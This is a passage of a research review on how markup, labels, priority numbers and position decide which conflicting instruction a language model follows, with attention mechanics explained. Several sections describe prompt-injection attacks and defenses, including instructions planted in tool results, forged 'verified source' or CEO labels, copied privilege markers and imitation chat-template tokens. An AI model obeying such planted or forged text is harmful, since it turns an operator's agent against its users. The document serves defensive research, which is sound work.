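No separator was best in every test. Either a newline or an exclamation mark came first in 10 of the 12 tests of open models, and Su and colleagues recommend both. But both did worse than the average separator on GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% with an at sign, 67.1% with a newline, 61.0% with an exclamation mark and 33.0% with a question mark.

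Part of GPT-4o's gap may come from the scoring. The researchers could read the open models' answers from the probabilities they assigned to the options, but GPT-4o had to write out its answer, which a program then extracted. The original program misread the replies, so the researchers replaced it.

Much of the difficulty may come from having to work out where one example ends and the next begins. When the prompt named the separator, Llama 3.1 70B's average score on CommonsenseQA rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on data with randomly varied separators and saw no consistent benefit. But after ordinary fine-tuning, that model's MMLU accuracy varied by only about one point across separators, so there was little to improve.

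Eliav's own experiments use prompts closer to an operator's. Five models each wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 compatible rules, formatted as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. With 80 rules or more, almost no reply followed all of them in any format. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the share of rules followed never differed by more than about two percentage points between markdown and plain text. One Qwen model did better with plain text, by 4.8 percentage points at 160 rules.

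Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the failed replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model checking its rules, and no essay.

Eliav found larger differences when models had to look up facts in very long texts. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all four formats gave nearly perfect results. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, however, Claude Sonnet 5 did better with plain text (86.7%) than with markdown (66.7%). Three-quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with markdown at that length were statements that it had too little information, so the format may have affected whether it tried to answer as well as its ability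 to find the fact.

### Emphasis on one of two conflicting instructions

None of these experiments gave a model conflicting instructions. Laddha and colleagues did in *WhoWins*, but they varied position, role, label and message boundaries, not markup. No published experiment seems to have put only one of two conflicting instructions in a heading, bold type, a list, a code fence or an XML tag and kept everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from studies that made one instruction stand out in some other way.

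*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) reports tests that added a prefix to one of two competing instructions. Across five models, an average of 3.8% of replies followed that instruction when it had no prefix, 26.3% when the prefix was lorem ipsum (meaningless filler text), and 55.1% when the prefix invoked a hierarchy. The filler gave the models no reason to prefer either instruction, so its effect suggests that models can become more likely to follow an instruction simply because it stands out or takes up more space.

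The gain varied widely between models. Filler raised the figure from 2.0% to 42.1% on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 10.0% to 14.2% on a small Mistral model. Bold type or a heading might have a similar effect, though a few asterisks add much less text than a line of filler and, unlike filler, have a familiar meaning.

Stressing in words that an instruction must be followed also helps on some models. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting system and user instructions, such as one to write at least 10 sentences and another to write fewer than five. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" before the system instruction raised the share of all replies that followed only that instruction from 47.0% to 63.8% on GPT-4o and from 14.2% to 31.7% on Llama 3.1 70B. On Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose only from 10.1% to 11.8%. With longer, more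 natural prompts, GPT-4o gained only 4.9 percentage points and Qwen2.5 7B did not improve.

Labeling instructions can also make a rule about their priority easier to follow. Geng and colleagues tested a system message that said which constraint took priority, with and without numbering the constraints, as in "Constraint 1: write in English". Numbering raised compliance from 36.6% to 71.4% on GPT-4o and from 33.0% to 75.8% on Llama 3.1 70B. The labels probably helped by making clear which constraint the rule meant, and they might have had little effect without the rule.

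In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared five wordings of the system instruction across 41 conflicts. One wording, which added that the configuration was locked and that the model must not deviate from it, raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points over the bare instruction but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. This wording claims authority as well as adding emphasis, so the result can't isolate the effect of emphasis.

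### Capitals and tags

Capital letters are a cleaner test because they change a passage's appearance without adding words. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) capitalized the words that contained the answer to a question, put the rest of the text in lower case, and measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each token. On Qwen2.5 7B, attention to the answer rose by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Across models without a reasoning phase, the average gain in accuracy was as high as 8.95 points.

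More attention didn't always produce better answers. Alternating capital and lowercase letters within the answer drew more attention from Qwen2.5 7B than full capitals, but accuracy fell. The largest drop on any model was 13.96 points, on Llama 3.1 8B. Unusual capitals can make words more prominent but also harder for the model to process.

In this experiment the capitals pointed to the correct answer, so the gain may only mean that models tend to choose whatever stands out. If so, a capitalized instruction could get a small advantage when instructions conflict, regardless of who wrote it. The advantage might disappear when models reason before answering, since the different uses of capitals then typically changed accuracy by less than half a point.

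XML tags mark the start and end of a passage with its name, as in `<policy>` and `</policy>`. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a test of such tags on instructions in a system that drafts bids for contracts. Each bid had a notes file that set out the positioning, the product choice and any overrides, and this file took priority over all other reference material. The researchers compared a prose version of the file with one in nested XML tags.

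A judge rated the output as answering in 23 of 31 runs with prose and 15 of 31 with XML, and the average share of restated material rose from 17.6% with prose to 25.0% with XML. The paper attributes this to the tags putting the organization requesting the bids at the top of the file, which made it more prominent than the instructions about what to write. With 31 runs per version, the difference in ratings is close to what chance could produce, but the result still counts against the idea that tags always strengthen the instructions inside them.

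### The missing experiment

The benchmark by Balp-Straffon and colleagues already has most of what a direct test of markup would need, including 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, 50 tasks to combine them with and programs that score the replies. To isolate the effect of markup, the test would put both instructions in one user message. One version of the prompt would have no markup. In each of the others, one of the two instructions would have a heading, bold type, capitals, a list marker, a code fence, an XML tag or a line of filler.

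Running 41 pairs in both orders with 50 tasks takes 4,100 prompts per model. Testing seven kinds of marking, each on the first and then on the second instruction, would take 57,400 more, for a total of 61,500. Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran 114,800 prompts per model for their study, so the number of prompts isn't a serious obstacle.

The test would need to use a meaningless tag name such as `<k7>`, because a name such as `<policy>` labels the text as well as delimiting it. It would also need to leave out any of the 41 conflicts in which an instruction's formatting could serve as an example of the reply it asks for. In one pair, for example, one instruction asks for capitals and the other for normal capitalization. If the first is itself written in capitals, it also shows the model what the reply should look like. The pairs about bullet points and HTML tags have the same problem.

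*Words Speak Louder Than Order*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma 4, comes close to this design. It gives the model two blocks of text that recommend different answers, under headings such as "Document A" or "Official Guideline". But it varies the wording of the headings, so it tests labels more than markup.

Some kinds of markup could well make a model less likely to follow an instruction. Writers use headings and bold type for things they want readers to notice, but often use quotation marks and code fences for text they are discussing. A model that has learned these conventions might follow a rule in bold more often and the same rule in a code fence less often.

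### Marking text as data

Many operators use delimiters to stop a model from obeying the text inside them. Hines and colleagues introduced a family of methods for this in 2024, called spotlighting, the simplest of which uses delimiters. *RAISED* (2026) describes how that version works in an agent. The operator says in the system prompt that tool results will appear between « and » and that the model must not follow instructions found there. Software then wraps every tool result in those marks before the model receives it.

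*LLMail-Inject* (2025), which documents a prompt injection contest built around an e-mail assistant, gives a more elaborate version. One pair of tags encloses the user's query and another encloses the retrieved e-mails. The tag names contain numbers, which makes them harder for an outsider to imitate. Some levels of the contest also put a fixed string of characters between the words of the e-mails. With a caret, for example, a sentence would read `The^meeting^moved^to^Tuesday`. Because the mark is next to every word, the model doesn't have to keep track of where the untrusted passage began. Another option is to encode the whole passage so that it no longer looks like ordinary text.

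*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compares delimiters with other defenses on three models. The table shows how often an instruction planted in a tool result succeeded.

| Model | No defense | Delimiters | User's request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

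Delimiters reduced successful attacks by about 41% on Llama, but by 12% on gpt-oss and 16% on Qwen. Under attack, agents using each of the three models completed at least as many of the users' tasks with delimiters as with no defense. When there was no attack, delimiters lowered Qwen's completion rate from 83.5% to 80.4% and raised the other two models' rates.

Repeating the user's request worked better than delimiters on every model. In the version *RAISED* describes, the software adds the request again after each tool result, which makes it the most recent instruction. This result fits the evidence that many models favor later messages, though the repetition also reminds the model of the task.

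The paper's own method, which parses tool results and checks them, cut the attack success rate to about 0.5% or less. It also reduced task completion more than delimiters do. With parsing first, Qwen3 32B completed 47.4% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 66.0% without a defense.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal reason why marking can't guarantee protection. If the marking is reversible, meaning that two different passages never look the same once marked, then however one model reacts to unmarked text, another model could react the same way to the marked version, including by obeying a planted instruction. The method is secure if the model never obeys marked text, but marking the text doesn't ensure this.

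Marks also show where a passage came from, but not which of its sentences are harmful. *PARSE* (2026) notes that spotlighting gives no signal when a planted instruction resembles the document around it. This is a particular problem when the user wants the model to act on what a document says. If someone asks an agent to carry out the steps in a procedures file, a ban on following anything in the file would block the task, but without the ban the agent could also follow any step an attacker had added.

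Delimiters are only useful in the right place, and models often misplace them when they write markdown. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, asked nine models for markdown documents containing code. In 38.0% of the complete replies in the main test, the content was right but the code fences were wrong. The usual cause was an outer fence that used the same character as a fence inside it, so the inner fence could close the outer one early. Changing the outer fence from backticks to tildes raised the share of correct boundaries from 7.2% to 37.0%. The study tested how models write markdown, not how they follow instructions in it, but such errors matter when agents pass marked text to one another. If a fence closes early, the next agent will read some of the quoted text as if it were outside the quotation.

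### What the laboratories say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* supports using markup to separate data from instructions. By default, it gives no authority to quoted text, JSON, XML or YAML, so the model should treat any instructions there as information. The spec does not report how often models follow this rule.

Developers also use XML tags to organize instructions they want the model to follow. The software assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) has a system prompt divided into tagged sections for tool rules, code style, testing and other matters. The paper notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend XML tags for complex prompts, and argues that tags make a model less likely to apply an instruction from one section to another. It gives this as a reason for the design but reports no measurement of the effect.

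Anthropic recommends tags to keep instructions, background material and examples apart. OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 suggests starting with markdown and says that XML also works well, but that JSON did particularly badly in OpenAI's tests as a format for large collections of documents. None of this advice covers whether a model follows a tagged instruction over an untagged one when the two conflict.

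Published tests support the advice about XML for only some models. In *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025), Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo did significantly better with prompts in XML, while Llama 3 and Mistral did significantly worse. Gemini and GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect from XML but did better with HTML. These tests again measured accuracy on a task.

The two uses of XML can also be confused when an operator puts both its own rules and a customer's e-mail in tags. The model can't tell from the tags alone which passage to obey, so it has to rely on the tag names and any explanation elsewhere in the prompt. An operator can reduce the ambiguity by stating outside the tags which sections contain rules and which contain material to read, as the spotlighting prompts do.

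## Can a written label or priority number settle a conflict?

Written labels and priority numbers change which instruction a model follows. Several recent models apply a simple numbered ranking in more than 90% of the replies that follow one conflicting instruction over another. But none of the tested methods works every time, and anyone who can add text to the context can also write a label.

### How often the system message wins

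*Control Illusion* first measured how well models follow a system message when the user message conflicts with it, then replaced the roles with ordinary words. Geng and colleagues used 100 short writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible constraints that a program can check. The pairs cover language (English or French), capital or lowercase letters, word count, sentence count, whether to include two keywords, and how often to use the word "like". One constraint went in the system message, and the other went in the user message with the task. They also tested each pair with the positions swapped, which makes 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 conflicts.

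When nothing contradicted a constraint, the six models followed it 80% to 91% of the time. When constraints conflicted, the share of replies that followed only the system message's constraint ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47.0% for GPT-4o. It was 20.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42.7% for GPT-4o mini. Repeating the task in the system message lowered this share to 31.3% for GPT-4o and 4.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, but raised it to 54.2% for GPT-4o mini.

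Many replies satisfied neither constraint, so the study also calculated a priority adherence ratio, which is the system message's win rate. A third measure, constraint bias, captures a model's habits. For this, both constraints went in the user message, in both orders, with no ranking:

> constraint bias = (share following A − share following B) ÷ (share following A + share following B)

If 60 replies use lowercase letters and 20 use capitals, the bias towards lowercase is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. Many of the measured biases were larger than 0.5. All six models were biased towards lowercase letters, more sentences and leaving the keywords out. Their length biases differed, with Qwen2.5 7B strongly biased towards fewer than 50 words and Llama 8B towards more than 300.

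These habits can't explain the lowest scores. Each constraint was in the system message half the time, so a model that followed its habits and ignored roles would have a win rate of 50%. GPT-4o mini's 47.5% is close to that, but Qwen's 14.4% and Claude's 23.6% are far below it, so both models favored the user's message. Position may be the reason, since that message came later and contained the task.

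Mentioning the conflict helped only some models. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of replies, and only 0.7% of those replies followed the user's constraint alone. Llama 70B mentioned it in 20.3% of replies, but 37.7% of those replies followed the user's constraint alone.

### Chief executives, journals and majorities

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. In one version, a CEO required one constraint and an intern the other. In another, the sources were a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog. In the third, a majority such as "90% of surveyed experts" supported one constraint and a minority the other. The researchers varied the order of the constraints and which one had the stronger source. The table shows how often models followed the system message or the stronger source.

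| Model | System message over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social authority influences models more than system and user roles do. They suggest that models learn to defer to social authority from the large amount of human writing in their first stage of training, and are introduced to roles only later.

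The comparison exaggerates the effect of the wording. In the system-message test, the constraint that was supposed to win was at a disadvantage because it always came first and was separate from the task. Neither constraint had that disadvantage in the tests of wording, so a model that ignored the sources would again score 50%. Attributing a constraint to the CEO raised its win rate only 4 points above that baseline on Qwen, and Claude followed the intern and the blog more often than the CEO and *Nature*. Only attributing a constraint to the majority raised its win rate on all three models, by 12 to 28 points.

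### A note from a "verified source"

A label can also change which claims a model accepts. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. Seven of the models switched to the wrong answer on about 45% to 88% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The rate was 44.7% for GPT-5.4, 65.4% for gpt-oss-20b and 87.5% for Grok-4.20. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched on 0.6%.

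Every version of the note named the same wrong answer, but in all five open-weight models, the most hesitant version changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" version changed the most.

The source influenced most of the models more than the user did. On gpt-oss-20b, the note raised the share of wrong answers by 79.3 percentage points, while the user's claim to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" raised it by 20.8. On GPT-5.4, the note raised it by 34.5 points and the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. "Pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", which could account for part of the gap. But when the researchers attributed an identical quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user, three open-weight models still agreed with the source more, by 20 to 50 points.

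Believing a claim is different from obeying an instruction. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could refuse a document's request to ignore its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task. If a web page said that the operator's policy had changed, the model might accept that claim as information and then follow the supposed new policy. The study did not test this case.

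### Changing only the source marker

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a source marker on agents that had to choose a tool or fill in one of its arguments. In one of the 450 tasks, the right action was to exchange an item. The researchers added the line "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items" to the context and marked its source as either `TRUSTED_CURRENT` or `UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL`. They kept the line's position and the rest of the text the same, including a policy explaining which sources could decide the action.

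Across five open-weight models, changing the marker changed the action in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% when the added line supported the right action. The models chose the wrong tool or argument 6.7% of the time with no added line, 12.2% with a competing line marked as trusted and 9.5% with the same line marked as untrusted. Marking the competing line as untrusted therefore removed only about half of the errors that the line added.

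The effect also varied by model. Changing the marker on a competing line altered 15.0% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's choices but only 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-4B rarely made mistakes with either marker, so a small response to the marker doesn't necessarily mean that a model chooses poorly.

### From one named winner to twelve levels

A developer can state which source takes priority instead of relying on a model's ideas about authority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested this on conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a skill, a file of procedures that a developer supplies to an agent. For example, a saved note might name one server for deployments while the skill names another. Adding a rule that the skill takes absolute precedence made two of three open-weight models follow the skill more often, but they still failed to follow it in 3% to 10% of runs. The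 rule made the smallest model less likely to follow the skill when the conflict was over facts or procedures.

The position of such a rule also matters. Geng and colleagues tested a rule that ranked numbered constraints. Moving it from the system message to the user message raised compliance from 70.5% to 80.7% on GPT-4o mini and from 38.7% to 53.7% on Qwen2.5 7B, perhaps because the rule was then next to the constraints it ranked.

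In the *WhoWins* Tiers test, Laddha and colleagues gave each conflicting instruction a priority from 1 to 6 and told the model that the lower number wins. The table shows how often the model followed the instruction with the lower number, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.32% | 52.91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.29% | 77.41% |
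| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.91% | 98.51% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.93% | 93.64% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 75.67% | 95.44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not available | 94.26% |

Thinking helped every Qwen 3 model with at least 4 billion parameters and every Qwen 3.5 model with at least 2 billion. Comparing priority numbers takes several steps, and written reasoning lets the model work through them. The runs with and without thinking used different sampling settings, which control how random the replies are, so thinking may not account for the whole gain.

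Even so, with just two tiers, no model in either mode obeyed the rule in at least 95% of usable replies. That measure also counts a reply that follows neither instruction as a failure. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking obeyed the rule in 98.51% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, but in 87.08% of all usable replies. Most of its failures were therefore replies that followed neither instruction. Both kinds of failure matter to a developer who needs the job done, but a clearer ranking would only help when the model chooses the wrong instruction.

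*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few role tags can't express all the differences in authority that an agent encounters, such as those between administrators, moderators and ordinary members of a group chat. Its method wraps each instruction in markers that give its privilege number, and states the rule for resolving conflicts at the start of the prompt. The instruction with the lower number wins, and if the numbers are equal, the later instruction wins.

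The benchmark has 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a small programming problem under 12 style instructions, each with its own privilege level. On average, the model should follow six of them and ignore the rest, which conflict with higher-privilege instructions. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions, with up to seven privilege levels, to prompts from 46 real agents. The researchers assigned the levels at random so that a model couldn't succeed by following whichever instruction sounded most important.

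The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%. Pandey contrasts this with GPT-5.4's reported score of over 99% on conventional two-level tests, but the scores aren't directly comparable. A task here is passed only if the reply follows every winning instruction and, for coding, the program works. A model that followed each of six style instructions 87% of the time, independently, would follow all six in 43% of tasks.

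Strict scoring explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell when Zhang and colleagues added levels but kept the number of winning instructions fixed. A second version changed the notation, giving each instruction a value such as 82 or 61, and the larger value won. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than 8 points, although the order of priority was the same. Choosing different numbers also changed the results, even when the order stayed the same.

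### Telling the model about the hierarchy

Operators can also state the general ranking in the system prompt. In *IHEval*, this barely helped and sometimes hurt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) studied a wider range of instructions, using 72 system prompts written for eight purposes, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification and following the instruction hierarchy. Some only named the goal, as in "Respect the instruction hierarchy", while others gave conditions for applying it or added a default for uncertain cases.

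Their analysis separates two reasons why a prompt might make a model refuse more harmful requests. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

> discrimination = z(H) − z(F)
>
> criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

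Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means the model is more willing to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, and a new prompt raises these shares to 93% and 31%. Discrimination stays at about 2 while the criterion falls from 0 to about −0.5, so the model refuses more unsafe requests only because it has become more willing to refuse.

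Real prompts mostly had this second effect. Across 13 models, the average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing, and the criterion shifted in the same direction for every model. Prompts with more detailed conditions and defaults also made models more willing to refuse, but discrimination stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The pattern was the same without the three newest closed models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each for this analysis.

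Prompts about the hierarchy raised the share of replies judged hierarchy-preserving from 1.32% to 9.12%. These figures don't measure how often models obeyed the ranking, because the judge, a language model, saw only the reply and used that category only if the reply explicitly mentioned something like instruction priority. If a model followed the system message without mentioning priority, the judge would usually count the reply as complying with a request. Many of the test items also contained no conflict.

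Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents' actions. Their policy about which sources to trust reduced errors from 14.9% to 9.5% when a competing line was untrusted, but also from 15.9% to 12.2% when the line was marked as trusted. The policy made the agents more accurate but barely changed the share of actions that depended on the marker, which was 5.1% without the policy and 5.4% with it. Two-thirds of the average improvement came from one model, Mistral Small, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite didn't improve.

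### A label that anyone can copy

Writing "Operator policy" above an instruction achieves little if the model ignores labels. Making the model follow labels more reliably would make the operator's policy more effective, but it would do the same for a forged copy, because anyone whose text enters the context can use the same words. For example, someone could send an e-mail that is signed as the CEO or publish a web page that labels its own claims as verified.

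Priority numbers have the same weakness. Suppose an operator gives the snake_case rule privilege 1, and the application pastes a customer's document into the same message. If the document contains a camelCase rule with a copied privilege 1 marker, a model that applied the ranking perfectly would follow the forged rule, because ties go to the later instruction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's software assigns the numbers and that end users can't. They also left attacks out of their benchmark, so a high score wouldn't show how a model handles forged markers.

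Software can reduce this risk by removing privilege markers from outside text before adding its own. Ordinary claims of authority are much harder to filter, because many honest documents mention chief executives, experts and verified sources. Role tags need similar protection. Laddha and colleagues cite an attack called *ChatInject*, in which a tool result contains imitation chat template markers that make part of its text look like a separate message. The attack succeeded more often with these markers than without them.

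Zhang and colleagues partly limit the damage from forged markers by keeping the ordinary instruction hierarchy above their privilege numbers. A number only ranks instructions within the same role, so a forged marker in a tool result shouldn't outrank the system message. But this depends on the model following the role order, and in the *WhoWins* tests the Qwen models often didn't.

Labels that lower a text's authority are safer, since an attacker gains nothing by copying an "untrusted" label. The software could put that label on all text from outside, and an attacker would have to remove it or persuade the model to ignore it. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, however, a competing line still caused extra errors when it was labeled untrusted.

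## What inside the model makes position and style count?

Position matters partly because the design shared by nearly all current language models gives the start of the context and the very last token more influence than most of the text in between, even before training. Style matters because models seem to infer who wrote a passage partly from its style and position, and only partly from its role tag. Researchers found this by examining the numbers a model computes as it produces a reply. Few of their experiments included two conflicting instructions, so there is still only weak evidence that these findings explain which instructions a model follows.

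### How earlier text reaches the reply

These models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates all the hidden states in a series of layers. It predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position, so an instruction can affect the reply only if information about it reaches that position.

Attention carries information between positions. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from the positions available to it, with weights that add up to 1. The weights depend on how well a query from the receiving position matches a key from each available position. When the model is about to write a field name, for example, the last position might put a weight of 0.6 on "snake_case" and spread the other 0.4 over the rest of the context.

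A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every later token can attend to the first, which can attend only to itself. Residual connections add attention's output to each token's existing hidden state, so each position keeps some of its own information from layer to layer.

Attention also needs information about distance. Llama and Qwen models supply it with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, and distant tokens tend to get less weight.

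Some tokens get large weights regardless of their meaning. Researchers call them attention sinks, and the first token in the context is usually one. This may be partly because the standard formula for turning matches into weights never sets a weight to exactly zero. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which a formula that allows zero weights weakened the sinks.

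### Four tokens and two layers

A small calculation shows how the mask favors early text. Suppose each position divides its attention equally among itself and the positions before it, regardless of content. After one layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 is half token 1 and half token 2, and position 3 has a third of each of the first three tokens. Position 4 has a quarter of each of the first four, so it doesn't favor any token yet.

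In the second layer, position 4 averages the four positions again, but these are now mixtures, and token 1 is in all of them:

> share of token 1 = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.521
>
> share of token 2 = (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.271
>
> share of token 3 = (1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.146
>
> share of token 4 = (1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.063

Now add residual connections, so that each layer keeps half of a position's own state and takes the other half from attention. A quarter of position 4's final state skips attention in both layers and comes entirely from token 4. Half of it passes through attention once, which spreads it evenly over the four tokens. The remaining quarter passes through attention twice and follows the shares above. Token 4 therefore recovers most of what it lost:

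> share of token 4 = ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391

| What position 4 draws from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Two layers, half of own state kept | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| Five layers, half of own state kept | 0.588 | 0.208 | 0.109 | 0.095 |

With two layers and residual connections, the toy model produces a lopsided U with its low point at token 3. By five layers, token 4's share has fallen below token 3's, so the U is gone and only primacy remains. The shape depends on the number of layers, the length of the text and how much each layer keeps (one half here, chosen for convenience).

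The toy model also leaves out most of what makes a language model useful. Real attention weights depend on content, so a relevant instruction in the middle can get more weight than the text around it. Real models also have several sets of attention weights per layer, process each position separately between attention steps, encode position, and learn all of this from data.

### The pattern in real networks

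*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives exact formulas for the same calculation with any number of tokens and layers, then compares them with real networks. In a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final hidden state. Influence was high at the beginning, low in the middle and high again at the last token. Removing the rotary encoding barely changed this, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them random. A trained copy of the model had the same overall U shape. The pattern therefore doesn't require training or rotary encoding, though both can reshape it. Chowdhury does not claim that this influence measures how well a model retrieves text.

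In Chowdhury's formula, the right arm of the U is a single spike at the last token. In a chat, that token belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's message, not to anyone's instruction, so the spike can't by itself explain why a model follows a later user message over an earlier one. The advantage has to extend back over the last message, and Chowdhury reports that training does spread the spike backward.

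Wu and colleagues proved that in a model with attention but no residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is. In the toy example, token 1's share rises from 25% after one layer to 52% after two and 72% after three. The first token's share doesn't approach 100% in real models with dozens of layers.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to residual connections. They estimated how much of the old state each layer keeps from the model itself, rather than assuming that every layer keeps half. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence. The average gap, on a scale that reflects how far one profile would have to shift to match the other, was 0.62 for the attention-only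 theory and 0.09 for theirs. Assuming a fixed half also gave much worse predictions than estimating the share, as the five-layer toy example would suggest.

In Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory, the causal mask favors early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that give more weight to nearby text favor recent ones. The balance depends on the model, and they don't claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped bias toward the beginning and end of its input. Their theory is therefore consistent with the opposite biases that models showed with lists of compatible instructions.

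### Layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) seem to have found that recency grows as text passes through the model, although it should fade if more layers mean more primacy. They slid a ten-word window over eight texts, so that each word appeared once in every position. For four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, they then estimated how much each position contributed at every layer to the prediction of the next word.

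In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. Their share rose steadily with depth, and in the final layer almost all of the total came from the last word. Primacy peaked in the early layers and then settled at a lower level.

The two results are compatible because the theories trace influence back to the original tokens, while Rahimi and colleagues measured which positions hold the useful information at a given layer. By the final layer, that information has to be at the last position, since the model makes its prediction from there. Information about an early instruction may have moved there many layers before. The growth of recency in their data therefore shows when the information moves, but is little evidence of which words it came from.

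The more informative finding is that the profiles were almost identical across the texts, even when the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense (correlations above 0.99). So on average, much of the position pattern comes from the model rather than the text. But these inputs were only ten words long. With 50 words, the middle contributed noticeably less, which is closer to the U-shaped pattern in long inputs.

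Training also makes models sensitive to breaks in the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with no separator, the trained Qwen2 model showed sharp spikes of influence at the joins, while the untrained one showed none. Chowdhury argues that each stretch between such breaks has a smaller U of its own. In *WhoWins*, the first of two conflicting lines usually won when both were in a single message, but not when each had its own message. If role tags also act as breaks, these smaller Us could be one reason. But nobody has measured influence around role tags, and a U within each message should help the end of the message as well as its first line.

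### Correcting the bias

Most of this evidence is about how information flows. Two groups changed the flow to see whether the answers changed as well.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, repeated the 20-passage test of Liu and colleagues with Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's attention to the passages formed a U, and still did after the researchers shuffled them. But the right passage also got more attention than another passage would have got in the same place. They therefore treated attention as a sum:

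> attention to a passage = relevance of the passage + bias of its position

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy passage in each position and measured the attention it received. They then subtracted that amount from the attention each real passage received in the same position. Suppose a relevant passage in the middle gets 5 units of attention where the dummy gets 2, and an irrelevant passage at the start gets 7 where the dummy gets 6. The subtraction leaves 3 units for the relevant passage and 1 for the irrelevant one, so the relevant passage now ranks higher.

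When the right passage was in the middle, ranking passages by ordinary attention put it in the top three 21% of the time, compared with 68% for attention corrected for position bias. Applying this correction to Vicuna and another 7-billion-parameter model raised their accuracy on middle passages by 6 to 15 percentage points. In many cases, the model's attention apparently reflected the passage's relevance, but the bias outweighed it. Hsieh and colleagues did not identify the root cause of the bias.

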